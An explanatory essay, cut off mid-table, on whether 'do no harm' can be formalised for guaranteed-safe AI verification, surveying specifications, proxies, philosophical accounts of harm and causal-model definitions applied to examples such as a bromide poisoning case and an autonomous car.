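# Formal safety proxies and the informal notion of harm: can "do no harm" be formalised?

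## What a verifier checks, and where harm comes in

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. A test checks the system on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the mathematics describes. The requirement must be written in a formal language, with fixed symbols and rules, so that a machine can check each step of the proof. "Do no harm" is not written in such a language. Its meaning depends on judgements about well-being, causes and what would have happened otherwise, and people who readily accept the phrase still disagree about particular cases.

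The problem has become a practical one because some researchers want AI systems to carry proofs of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches that would provide them. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A **specification** is a statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do.
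- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **verifier** is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

Their definition adds a condition on each part. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle through collective deliberation. The verifier must give a guarantee, either in numbers or as a proof. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should overestimate the possible effects.

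Verification includes a world model because harm happens outside the machine. A specification that covers only inputs and outputs can rule out certain strings of text, but it cannot describe what happens to the person who reads them.

### What the proof establishes

An appendix to the paper states the definition in symbols. A policy π is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed and done so far. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set rather than a single distribution allows for ignorance. Where nobody knows how a person will react, the model can list many possible reactions, and the verifier has to check all of them. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no user comes to harm within a year. The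 verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a range people have agreed to permit.

None of these expressions includes a term for the real world, so the proof shows only that the system meets ψ to the stated degree if the world behaves as *m* describes. It does not show that *m* is accurate or that ψ captures what anyone meant by harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification inside the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent after 10,000, so even a flawless proof can support a rather weak assurance. No comparable formula covers an error in ψ, since the calculation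 assumes that meeting the specification is what people wanted.

### A chatbot that must never give harmful advice

Writing the specification is routine for many machines. For example, a drone must stay inside a region, or a robot must not collide with anything. The engineers' models already include the positions and speeds that these rules use. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such rules with the requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice, and ask how to formalise it.

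A verifier cannot check the sentence as it stands, because "harmful" is undefined. A proof system can use an undefined symbol in an argument, but it cannot prove that a particular answer is or is not harmful until someone defines the word.

The easiest definition of harm to write, a list of statements the chatbot must not make, fails because the same statement can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man of 60 who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he seasoned his food with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum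 of 7.3. The physicians never saw his conversation, but they suspect that the swap was meant for other purposes, such as cleaning, for which the statement may be unobjectionable. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning.

Whether an answer is harmful depends on the reader's circumstances as well as the use. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from three chatbots to questions about health and money, then had a language model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when the judge had no information about the user. The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, someone with several compounding problems such as debt, illness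 and isolation. For users of low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6. The paper did not validate the automated judge against human ratings on any large scale and advises caution about the exact numbers, but the direction of the effect held for all three chatbots and both subjects. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not fully close the gap.

So the definition has to refer to outcomes, and the world model has to be detailed enough to predict them. But if the specification calls advice harmful whenever the person who follows it ends up in a bad state, good advice to the dying will count as harmful. The definition has to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, a course of events that never took place. In the bromide case, the man had already resolved to give up chloride. If he would have dropped the plan without the chatbot's answer, the answer caused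 his three weeks in hospital. But if he would have found the same swap on a website the next day, the answer left him no worse off, and yet few people would call it harmless.

Someone has to choose the comparison as part of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that uses a "default" level of well-being, which the model's author must supply for each context. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government research programme in this field, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". For a chatbot, it is not obvious what doing nothing would be. It might be silence, a refusal, or a referral to a doctor, and these can affect a worried person quite differently.

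Someone writing a formula for harm would face disputed cases even with all the facts and a settled comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, meaning that in borderline cases people disagree about whether someone has suffered harm at all. For example, a blunt answer about a poor prognosis distresses a patient but also lets him plan, and some people would count the distress as harm while others would not. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, adds two difficulties. Some laboratory protocols serve benign and dangerous experiments equally well, and a person can split a harmful task into harmless pieces. A formula returns a value for every case, including the disputed ones, so whoever writes it has to take sides.

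One way to avoid these problems would be to require only that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is hard when nobody can read the model's workings. This requirement would also leave harm undefined, because it would rely on whatever concept of harm the system had picked up in training.

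### Two gaps

A "no harm" guarantee can thus fail because the world model doesn't match the world or because the specification doesn't match the **intent**, meaning what the people who asked for "no harm" meant, as shown by their considered judgements of cases. Systems engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation, which Song and colleagues describe as the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" respectively.

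The more prominent criticism concerns the gap between the model and the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because its advocates must still show that the model is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. How far such guarantees can be achieved in practice is a separate dispute.

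A specification can fail to capture what was intended even when the model of the world is perfect. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from ordinary programming, where nothing about the outside world is in doubt. A language model wrote a specification for a program that should return the elements common to two lists. The specification required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The repair changed "only if" to "if and only if", so that every element occurring in both lists must also appear in the result. A chatbot that never answers anything similarly satisfies "never gives harmful advice", unless the specification counts withholding a needed warning as harm.

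Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle, or independent source of right answers, for a specification. Engineers can test code against a specification, but to test the specification itself they have to ask people about particular cases. Making proofs easier to produce will not help with this. Ammann expects that as automated proof search grows, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which humans must then audit carefully.

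### Missed harm and false alarm

Harm is so hard to define that engineers usually have a verifier check a **proxy** instead, a formal condition that is easier to define or measure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that proxies exist for many complex concepts, but warn that a proxy that matches human judgement in normal conditions can stop matching it once a system optimises against the proxy.

One possible safety proxy for the chatbot is a rule that its answers must not recommend any substance on a fixed list of poisons. Suppose the list includes bleach but omits sodium bromide because nobody thought of it. The rule's results can then match or differ from considered judgement in four ways.

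| | Judged harmful | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy forbids** | Harm caught: "drink diluted bleach" | **False alarm**: "disinfect the sink with bleach" |
| **Proxy passes** | **Missed harm**: "season your food with sodium bromide" | Rightly passed: "season your food with herbs" |

A proxy misses a harm when it passes a case that people judge harmful after careful thought, and it raises a false alarm when it forbids a case that they judge harmless. Lahiri measures software specifications in the same two ways, using the terms completeness (the specification rejects wrong behaviour) and soundness (it does not reject right behaviour).

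A proof affects the two errors differently. If a verifier has shown that the chatbot always obeys the rule, and the world model is accurate, then the chatbot never produces anything from the top row. Any harm it still does is missed harm, and further proofs against the same rule will not reveal it. False alarms show up as refusals, which users notice and complain about. Adding sodium bromide to the list would have protected the man in the case report, but the chatbot would also have refused anyone with a legitimate use for it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary for it. Choosing such a specification means accepting false alarms to exclude missed harm.

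### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues place ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7. The middle column of the table below gives their levels, and the last column adds where harm would enter at each.

| Level | The specification | Where harm enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nowhere |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference | In the judges' own sense of the word |
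| 2 | Text in natural language, which an opaque AI system interprets | As an undefined word that the AI system applies |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | Through a hand-written proxy, such as a list or a threshold |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Through a learned proxy: a network trained to recognise harm |
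| 5 | A formal whole made of parts that AI writes and humans audit | Through a definition or proxy in audited pieces |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at great effort | Through a formal definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | As one part of a full account of human values |

Much current practice with chatbots is close to Level 2. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes developers who write safety rules in ordinary language and train separate "guardrail" models to judge whether an output complies.

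The distance between Levels 3 and 6 is easiest to see in DNA synthesis. Among the tasks that need no complex specification, Dalrymple and colleagues include building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that, as he reads it, would require such machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine can meet the first requirement by comparing each sequence with a list of prohibited ones. Meeting the second would take a definition of harm to humans and a model of human biology. An engineer who builds the first because the second is out of reach is using the list as a proxy for harm, and has to ask which dangerous sequences are missing from it.

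The scale ranks each level by the safety it would provide *if successfully implemented*. That condition matters because a comprehensive definition that gets harm wrong can allow more harm than a short list that is right about the few things it covers, so a higher level is not evidence of a smaller gap between specification and intent.

Writing or judging a "no harm" specification has a natural order. The author first defines harm, then tests the definition on cases where people's judgements are firm. If the definition is too hard to compute, the author substitutes a proxy and measures how often the two disagree. The author then bounds the harm that still gets through, including when a capable system optimises against the proxy. Last, someone must judge whether the guarantee is good enough for the intended use. The early steps are hard to skip, because a measured rate of missed harm means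 little until the author has said which cases count as harm.

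## Choosing an account of harm

Philosophers, too, test definitions of harm against considered judgements of particular cases. Most of the cases are invented, so that the philosopher can stipulate exactly what would have happened otherwise. They usually ask what it takes for an event, such as an action, to harm a person. The definitions all refer to well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, but leave what it consists of to other theories.

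### Four definitions

On the **counterfactual comparative account**, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. This is the most popular of the four accounts, and Feinberg, Feit and Klocksiem have all defended versions of it. Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) states the account in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone. On this version, an event harms a person overall if they are worse off as a result of it than they are in the world without the event that is most similar to the actual world.

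On the **temporal comparative account**, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they were before. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, names Velleman as a defender and also argues for a temporal version. Perry agrees that a person must end up worse off than before to be harmed, but holds that this is not enough.

On the **non-comparative account**, an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or disease. The state they were in before, or would otherwise have been in, does not matter. Shiffrin and Harman are its best-known defenders.

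On the **causal account**, an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg point out in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that philosophers understand "bad state" in different ways. If it means a state that is bad in itself, the causal account is the same as the non-comparative one. If it means a state worse than the person's earlier one, the result is a causal form of the temporal account. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with a historical baseline of this kind. Gardner and others have developed a third version, in which a bad state is one the person would have been better off not being in. Only this third version is a new view, so the label "causal" is best kept for it.

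The causal account in this sense is easy to confuse with the counterfactual one. Suppose a push breaks someone's wrist. The counterfactual account compares their life with how it would have gone without the push, while the causal account compares it with how it would have gone without the broken wrist.

Whichever definition they choose, authors also have to decide between overall harm and *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery is invasive, so it harms the patient in one respect, but it benefits the patient overall. Unruh's example is a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. Most writers on the counterfactual account mean overall harm, and some apparent disagreements arise because one side means overall harm and the other means *pro tanto* harm.

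### Five test cases

Bradley, the best-known sceptic about the concept of harm, devised the first two of these cases. Norcross devised the third.

- **Heart attack.** Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him.
- **Golf clubs.** Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have enjoyed them. The Joker persuades Batman to keep them.
- **Choking.** A coach named Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has taken anger-management classes, and without the techniques he learned there he would have dismembered Phil.
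- **Creation.** Betty creates a child who has a good life overall but dies of a disease at about the age of ten. If she had not acted, the child would never have existed.
- **Painless killing.** Someone kills a person who feels nothing and would otherwise have had many good years.

The creation case is an instance of Parfit's non-identity problem. When an act determines who will exist, the people it brings into existence are not worse off than they would have been without it, because without it they would not have existed.

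The table gives the verdicts that follow from the four definitions before anyone repairs them.

| Case | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | No harm, unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have | Harm, through the pain | Harm, through the pain | Harm, because he would be better off if he were not dead |
| Golf clubs | Harm, if Batman would otherwise have given them | No harm | No harm | Harm, if Batman's decision causes Robin to lack the clubs |
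| Choking | No harm, and in fact a benefit | Harm | Harm | Depends on how one describes the state |
| Creation | No harm | No harm | Harm, through the disease | Harm, through the disease |
| Painless killing | Harm | Harm only if the dead have a level of well-being | No harm | Harm |

Whether the choking counts as harm on the causal account depends on which state we imagine Phil without. He would have been better off without "being injured", but he might have escaped "having a damaged windpipe" only by being dismembered.

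Few people doubt that it is harmful to choke someone or to kill someone painlessly. The counterfactual account gets the choking case wrong, and the non-comparative account gets the painless killing wrong. To get both right, the temporal account needs an assumption about the dead, and the causal account needs a suitable description of Phil's injuries.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

The heart attack is a case of **preemption**, in which one event causes a bad outcome that another event would otherwise have caused. Philosophers usually treat the choking as preemption too, although in that case the alternative is a worse outcome. Bradley objects that the cannonball seems irrelevant to whether the heart attack harmed Batman.

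Klocksiem replies that the heart attack is harmful in some respect but not overall, and Hanna agrees. If Batman had known that he was about to die either way, he would have had little reason to care which event killed him, apart from the pain. Bradley grants that this reply is somewhat plausible.

The reply needs a definition of harm in some respect. Hanna starts from the idea that an event harms someone in some respect if it is bad in itself for them, brings about something bad in itself, or prevents something good. This definition fails when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either alone would have killed him instantly and painlessly. Neither shot prevents anything good, since the other would have killed him anyway, so neither counts as harmful. Hanna therefore borrows Feit's idea of **plural harm**, on which several events can harm a person together even if none of them does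 so alone. The two shots together deprived the man of his future, since he would have lived if neither had hit him, and each is harmful in some respect because it belongs to that group. The same addition covers the heart attack and the cannonball. It also requires a rule for which events belong to the group, and Hanna notes that a good rule must include neither too many nor too few.

The choking case is harder to explain away. Bradley objects that, on the counterfactual account, a person can make his painful actions beneficial just by becoming a "rage-filled lunatic" who would otherwise have done much worse. Plural harm does not help, because Feit's account also implies that the choking is beneficial overall.

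Hanna's solution depends on how much control Knight has. If choking Phil is the only way Knight can stop himself from dismembering him, Hanna accepts that the choking benefits Phil. If Knight acts freely, he could have left Phil alone, and Hanna uses a different comparison. A free act harms someone overall if they would have been better off had the agent not freely performed an act *of that type*. The agent's fundamental intentions determine the type. Knight intends both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself, but the intention to hurt is fundamental because it explains what he did and what he would have done instead. So the right comparison is with a world in which Knight does not try to hurt Phil at all.

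This gives the expected verdict, but it makes harm depend on a disputed assumption about free will and on facts about motivation that can be hard to establish. In a variant that Hanna discusses, Knight will steal Phil's life savings unless he kicks Phil, so he kicks him. The intentions behind the kick and the theft seem to differ, so the kick would count as a benefit. Hanna answers that either Knight lacks control, in which case the kick is a benefit, or his fundamental intention is "to either steal from Phil or kick Phil". A critic may suspect that intentions can be described so flexibly that Hanna is choosing the description to fit the verdict.

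Immerman offers a counterexample in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Suppose Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If he had not intended to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help Phil by hitting him with the bat, which would have been worse than the choking. Hanna's definition then implies that the choking was harmless. De Villiers-Botha also argues in *Harm* that Hanna's defence fails, and that the objections from preemption and from failing to benefit have the same source.

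Norcross draws a different lesson from his own case. He holds that an act harms someone if they are worse off than they would have been under the "appropriate" alternative, and that conversational context determines which alternative is appropriate. Immerman replies that the choking still seems harmful when the storyteller has just made the dismemberment explicit. Eggleston, who defends the standard counterfactual account in *Some Acts Really Harm*, objects that, on Norcross's view, a person could deny that an act was harmful and still insist that it had been true to call it harmful the day before. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) that he would not have bothered to defend the view if it were already familiar, and he accepts that harm, so understood, cannot play a fundamental role in ethical theory.

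### Failing to benefit

The golf clubs example raises the opposite worry, that the counterfactual account implies harm where there is none. Bradley says Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

Hanna denies that the account turns every failure to benefit into a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. The closest world without that decision may be one where the idea never crossed his mind, and Robin is no better off there. The golf clubs are different because Batman already intended to give them away. Hanna argues that the Joker slightly harms Robin by preventing a benefit, just as a thief harms a patient by stealing medicine on its way to her. But the Joker prevents the benefit only by getting Batman to change his mind, so if the Joker's persuasion harms Robin in this way, Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too.

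Hanna thinks people resist this conclusion because they moralise harm, meaning that they are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong or badly motivated. Anyone who finds the loss too trivial can add a threshold, so that an event is harmful only if it makes things worse by at least a certain amount, but the problem would remain when the gift is large. Johansson and Risberg think it is unclear whether Batman's decision harms Robin, and that suspending judgement may be the reasonable response.

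A case in which the recipient gains is harder for the counterfactual account. Immerman describes someone who cheers up a sad friend with kind words. If he had not spoken, he would have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up even more. The counterfactual account therefore implies that his kind words harmed her. The causal account has a similar problem. In one of Johansson and Risberg's cases, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs instead of an even better one. Robin would have been better off if he had not been in the state of having merely very good clubs, so the causal account also implies that the gift harmed him.

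### Comparing an act with doing nothing

Many of these disputes are about the baseline, which is the situation an account compares with what happened. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman sets three conditions for a good baseline.

First, the baseline should hold outside factors constant. A patient with a worsening disease receives a treatment that slows her decline. She is worse off after the treatment than before, so on the simple temporal account the treatment harmed her, although the disease did the damage. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Johansson and Risberg describe the opposite error. A mother gives her recovering son a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He stays exactly as ill as he was, so on the temporal account the drug did not harm him.

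Second, the baseline should be neutral, meaning that the alternative act neither helps nor harms the person. With a harmful baseline such as dismemberment, even a serious injury looks good by comparison.

Immerman's third condition is that harm and obligation should be independent. An account violates this condition if it compares what someone did with the moral minimum, the least that morality requires of them. Such an account counts Knight's choking of the player as harmful, but it gives the wrong result when a parent can stop a dog from attacking a toddler only by throwing a rock at the dog. The parent who throws the rock does what morality requires, so the account implies that the injured dog suffered no harm.

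Immerman concludes that an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. On this **worse than nothing account**, the choking harms Phil, the kind words do not harm the friend, and Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the clubs. Pushing someone out of the way of a car does not harm them overall, even if they skin a knee.

Neglect is an awkward case for this account. An owner who ignores a dog does nothing to it, so the account implies that the neglect does not harm the dog. Immerman replies that the neglect is very wrong without being a harm. Other things being equal, harming is worse than failing to help, but letting a child drown is still far worse than stepping on a stranger's foot. This position is coherent, but it means that a "no harm" requirement would not cover such neglect, even if its writer intended it to.

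*The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) raises a more serious objection. Alexander kicks Brian hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would still have been kicked without the song. But he would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the *singing* harmed him. In the reverse case, the kick is softer and the song is so pleasant that the victim is better off than if the singer had done nothing. The account then implies that the kick was harmless.

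One repair is to judge the agent's total effect on the victim, but then a painful kick may not count as harm if the pleasure of a good song from the same agent outweighs it. Another is to ask what would have happened if the agent had performed only the act in question. Johansson and Risberg object with a case in which someone injects two chemicals at once. Together the chemicals produce enormous pleasure, but either alone would produce enormous pain, so the repaired account implies that each injection was harmful.

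The ordinary counterfactual account handles all of these cases because it removes one act and leaves the other. It fails in the choking case because, when Knight's act is removed, something worse happens instead. Immerman's account avoids that problem by removing everything the agent does to the victim, so it can't separate the effects of one act from those of another.

### Existence and painless death

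The non-comparative account has its clearest advantage in the creation case. Betty's child suffers from a disease, which is bad in itself, so she has harmed him even though he would otherwise not have existed. Accounts that compare the child's life with an earlier or alternative life have nothing to compare it with. But the lack of comparison counts against the non-comparative account when someone dies painlessly. Most philosophers deny that being dead is bad in itself, and a painless death need not involve any other bad state. Death is usually bad because of what it takes away, which can only be seen by comparing two lives.

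Gardner (2014) rejects the non-comparative account but argues that an appeal to harm can still solve the non-identity problem. Her causal approach compares the child's condition with its absence. The child would probably have lived to old age without the disease, so he is in a bad state, and Betty's act led to it. A painless killing is harmful for a similar reason. Boonin, another defender of the counterfactual account, denies that creating someone in this way harms them. Johansson and Risberg again find the case unclear, since the same act gave the child both a worthwhile life and a fatal illness.

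Despite this reach, the causal account has problems of its own. In one of Johansson and Risberg's cases, a hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease, and only one of them can give him a pill. The first 99 have ordinary pills, and the last has one that also tastes of strawberries. The first fan cures him, which leaves him moderately well off. In the closest world where he is not *moderately* well off, he gets the strawberry pill and is slightly better off. The first fan's cure therefore counts as a harm, although nothing she could have done would have left him better off. A defender can question which world is closest, but the verdict then depends on fine details of how to compare possible worlds.

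### Is harm a jumble?

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley concluded from failures like these that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble". He recommended that moral theorists replace the concept with better-behaved notions. He objects to using the concept of harm to state people's reasons for avoiding what they call harmful, but he does not deny that they have those reasons.

Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing definitions does not show that the concept of harm is a jumble, by which they mean a list of unrelated conditions. If it were such a list, adding conditions to a definition might cover the harms it misses. But in some of the counterexamples, including Bradley's own golf clubs example, the definition is already too broad, and adding alternatives can only make it broader. Their reply does not rule out a concept full of arbitrary exceptions, which would also be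 messy.

Bradley also suspects that moralising distorts people's judgements about harm. Johansson and Risberg point out that this would help anyone trying to define harm, because a definition need not agree with judgements known to be distorted. Hanna uses this argument to defend the counterfactual account. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several other grounds for scepticism, including the claims that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and finds that none makes a good case. Even Wingårdh, who attacks counterfactual accounts in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), says that objections from special cases have limited force.

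Johansson and Risberg also propose their own definition, on which an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects their well-being. This counts the choking as harm, since being choked plainly has a bad effect on Phil, whatever Knight would otherwise have done. It leaves the golf clubs case unclear, as they think it should. They admit that the definition is less informative than its rivals. They suspect that what makes an effect adverse is sometimes a causal fact, sometimes a counterfactual one and sometimes neither.

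If they are right, harm is a single concept and Bradley's argument fails. But a verifier could not use their definition, because "adversely affects" would be as undefined as "harm" was. The lack of a single underlying condition is a problem for anyone writing a specification, even if the concept of harm is legitimate.

The cases suggest that there is a notion of harm to define, and probably more than one. The choking left Phil better off than he would otherwise have been, but worse off than if Knight had left him alone. Robin ended up worse off than he would otherwise have been, but no worse off than if Batman had left him alone. Nobody in the debate disputes these comparisons, only which of them deserves the name "harm". Distinguishing overall harm from harm in some respect makes the heart attack less puzzling, and distinguishing harm from wrongdoing does the same for neglect.

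Bradley's advice is therefore useful to a specification writer, who can state several exact conditions, such as "causes no severe pain" and "leaves nobody worse off than if the system had done nothing", without deciding which of them defines harm. The writer still has to find out which conditions matter to the people who asked for "no harm". A separate argument, that evaluative concepts have no complete descriptive definition, would apply even if every case above had a settled answer.

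### What each choice requires of a specification

The choice between overall harm and harm in some respect affects every definition. A rule against harm in any respect forbids life-saving surgery. A rule against overall harm permits the surgery, but it also permits a system to cause someone pain, even without their consent, whenever the later gains are large enough.

The counterfactual account requires a world model that predicts what would have happened without each act, including what the system itself would have done instead. The account is dangerous because it favours systems that would otherwise have done something worse. Johansson and Risberg discuss a case of Carlson's in which Batman can press one of four buttons. The first would leave him very well off, the second slightly less so, the third very badly off and the fourth worse still. If he did not press the second button, he would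 press the first, and if he did not press the third, he would press the fourth. On the counterfactual account, pressing the second button harms him and pressing the third does not, so a verifier using this account would reject the second and approve the third, even though the third leaves him much worse off.

The author can avoid this by choosing a default that does not depend on what the system is disposed to do. Immerman's baseline is one candidate, but it requires an exact account of "doing nothing", and it does not count neglect as harm. A chatbot that stayed silent while a user described a plan to eat sodium bromide would not have harmed him on this definition, so the author would need to add a separate duty to warn. The author also has to decide what counts as one act. If a long answer contains much useful advice and one dangerous dose, a test of its total effect may judge the whole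 answer harmless.

The temporal account requires much less, because the model only has to compare a person's well-being before and after an event. But it predictably counts a treatment that only slows a decline as harmful, and it misses harm when something stops a patient from recovering. It suits settings where people's condition would otherwise stay roughly constant, which is often not the case in medicine.

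The non-comparative account requires a list of states that are bad in themselves and a criterion for when the system has caused one. Severe pain and serious disease are natural entries. Death needs a separate entry, since a painless death would otherwise not count as harm. Such a rule does not excuse an injury on the grounds that something worse would otherwise have happened, but for the same reason it forbids pushing someone out of the way of a car if the push injures them.

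The causal account covers the widest range of the five cases but requires the author to specify the most. The author has to say which states count, how finely to describe them, what it takes for an act to cause them, and what would replace each state if it were absent. Philosophers can leave readers to infer some of these details from the story, but a causal model needs a variable or an equation for each one.

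## Writing harm as a formula in a causal model

Two papers published in 2022 define harm precisely enough for a computer to apply their definitions. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, starts from the counterfactual comparative account. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, starts from a version of the causal account.

Both definitions need a causal model, a utility function that scores outcomes for the person affected, and a **default** (an action or level of well-being) to compare an outcome with when deciding whether it is a harm. Given these inputs, either definition gives an answer in every case. The two groups disagree about what the inputs should be, and get different amounts of harm for the same pair of medical treatments.

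### Causal models and actual causation

A **causal model** is a set of variables and equations that shows what would happen if any variable had a different value. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from the variables that directly influence it. The models used here contain no loops, so once the outside values are known, the rest can be calculated in order.

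The man who ate sodium bromide makes a small example. Suppose that he would have found the same swap on a website the next day if the chatbot had not suggested it. Four variables describe the story, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *A*: the chatbot suggests bromide. Its value comes from outside the model.
- *B*: he eats bromide because of the chatbot. *B* = *A*.
- *W*: he eats bromide because of the website. *W* = not *B*.
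- *P*: he is poisoned. *P* = *B* or *W*.

In what actually happened, *A* = 1, so *B* = 1, *W* = 0 and *P* = 1. To find out what would have happened without the suggestion, the modeller *intervenes*, which means setting *A* to 0, leaving the other equations unchanged and recalculating. Now *B* = 0 and *W* = 1, and *P* is still 1.

Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The chatbot's suggestion fails this test because the website would have done the same damage. This is another case of preemption. Beckers and colleagues model the heart attack and the cannonball with equations of the same form.

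Definitions of **actual causation**, meaning what it takes for one particular event to have caused another, are meant to handle such cases. Beckers and colleagues adapt one of Halpern's. On their version, *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ caused the outcome *o* rather than *o*′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and the outcome *o* both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables such that, if the modeller holds them at the values they actually had and sets *X* to *x*′, the outcome becomes *o*′.
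- **AC3.** The cause has no superfluous parts.

If the set in AC2 is empty, the condition is the but-for test. In the bromide case, the modeller can hold *W* at 0 because the man did not use the website. Setting *A* to 0 then gives *P* = 0, so the suggestion caused the poisoning. These events could not have occurred together if the story is true, since without the chatbot he would have gone to the website. The modeller holds *W* at 0 to isolate the route by which the poisoning actually came about.

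Not everyone accepts this definition. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that a universal mathematical definition of actual causation has been hard to find, and that some writers prefer several definitions to one. Beckers and colleagues think that most of what they say about harm would still hold under a different definition.

### Harm as an outcome below a default

Beckers and colleagues add three things to a causal model: a single outcome variable *O*, a utility *u* between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility *d*. An event *X* = *x* **harms** a person if it meets the first two of these conditions, and **strictly harms** them if it meets all three:

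- **H1.** The actual outcome *o* is worse than the default: *u*(*o*) < *d*.
- **H2.** There is an alternative *x*′ such that *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ caused *o* rather than some better outcome *o*′.
- **H3.** The outcome *o*″ that would really have followed from *x*′ is no worse than the actual one: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″).

H2 lets the modeller hold other variables fixed, as in AC2, while H3 does not. The two can therefore give different results for the same alternative.

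H1 separates harm from failing to benefit. If Robin's default is to have no golf clubs, Batman does not harm him by keeping the clubs instead of giving them to him. H2 is needed because the default may be unattainable. If surgery can relieve a patient's disease only temporarily, she is still below the default of good health after a successful operation. The surgery did not harm her, because nothing would have left her better off.

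H2 also considers every available alternative, not only the one the agent would otherwise have chosen. In one example, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could have left Batman alone, so under H2 he harmed Batman. For the same reason, H2 avoids the perverse result in Carlson's four-button case, where an agent escapes blame for a terrible choice because he would otherwise have made a worse one.

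### The autonomous car

In their main example, an autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. The autonomous car's makers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so it does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

Beckers and colleagues give the outcome *O* three values, which are also Bob's utilities: 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the injury from the fence and 0 for the injury from the collision. The table shows the equations and the values in four calculations. The last column requires Bob's proposed change to the model.

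| Variable | Equation | What happened | Car does nothing | Car does nothing, *CH* held at 0 | Car alerts Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C*: a stationary car is ahead | From outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *F*: the system's action | *F* = *C* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *FH*: the car hits the fence | *FH* = *F* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
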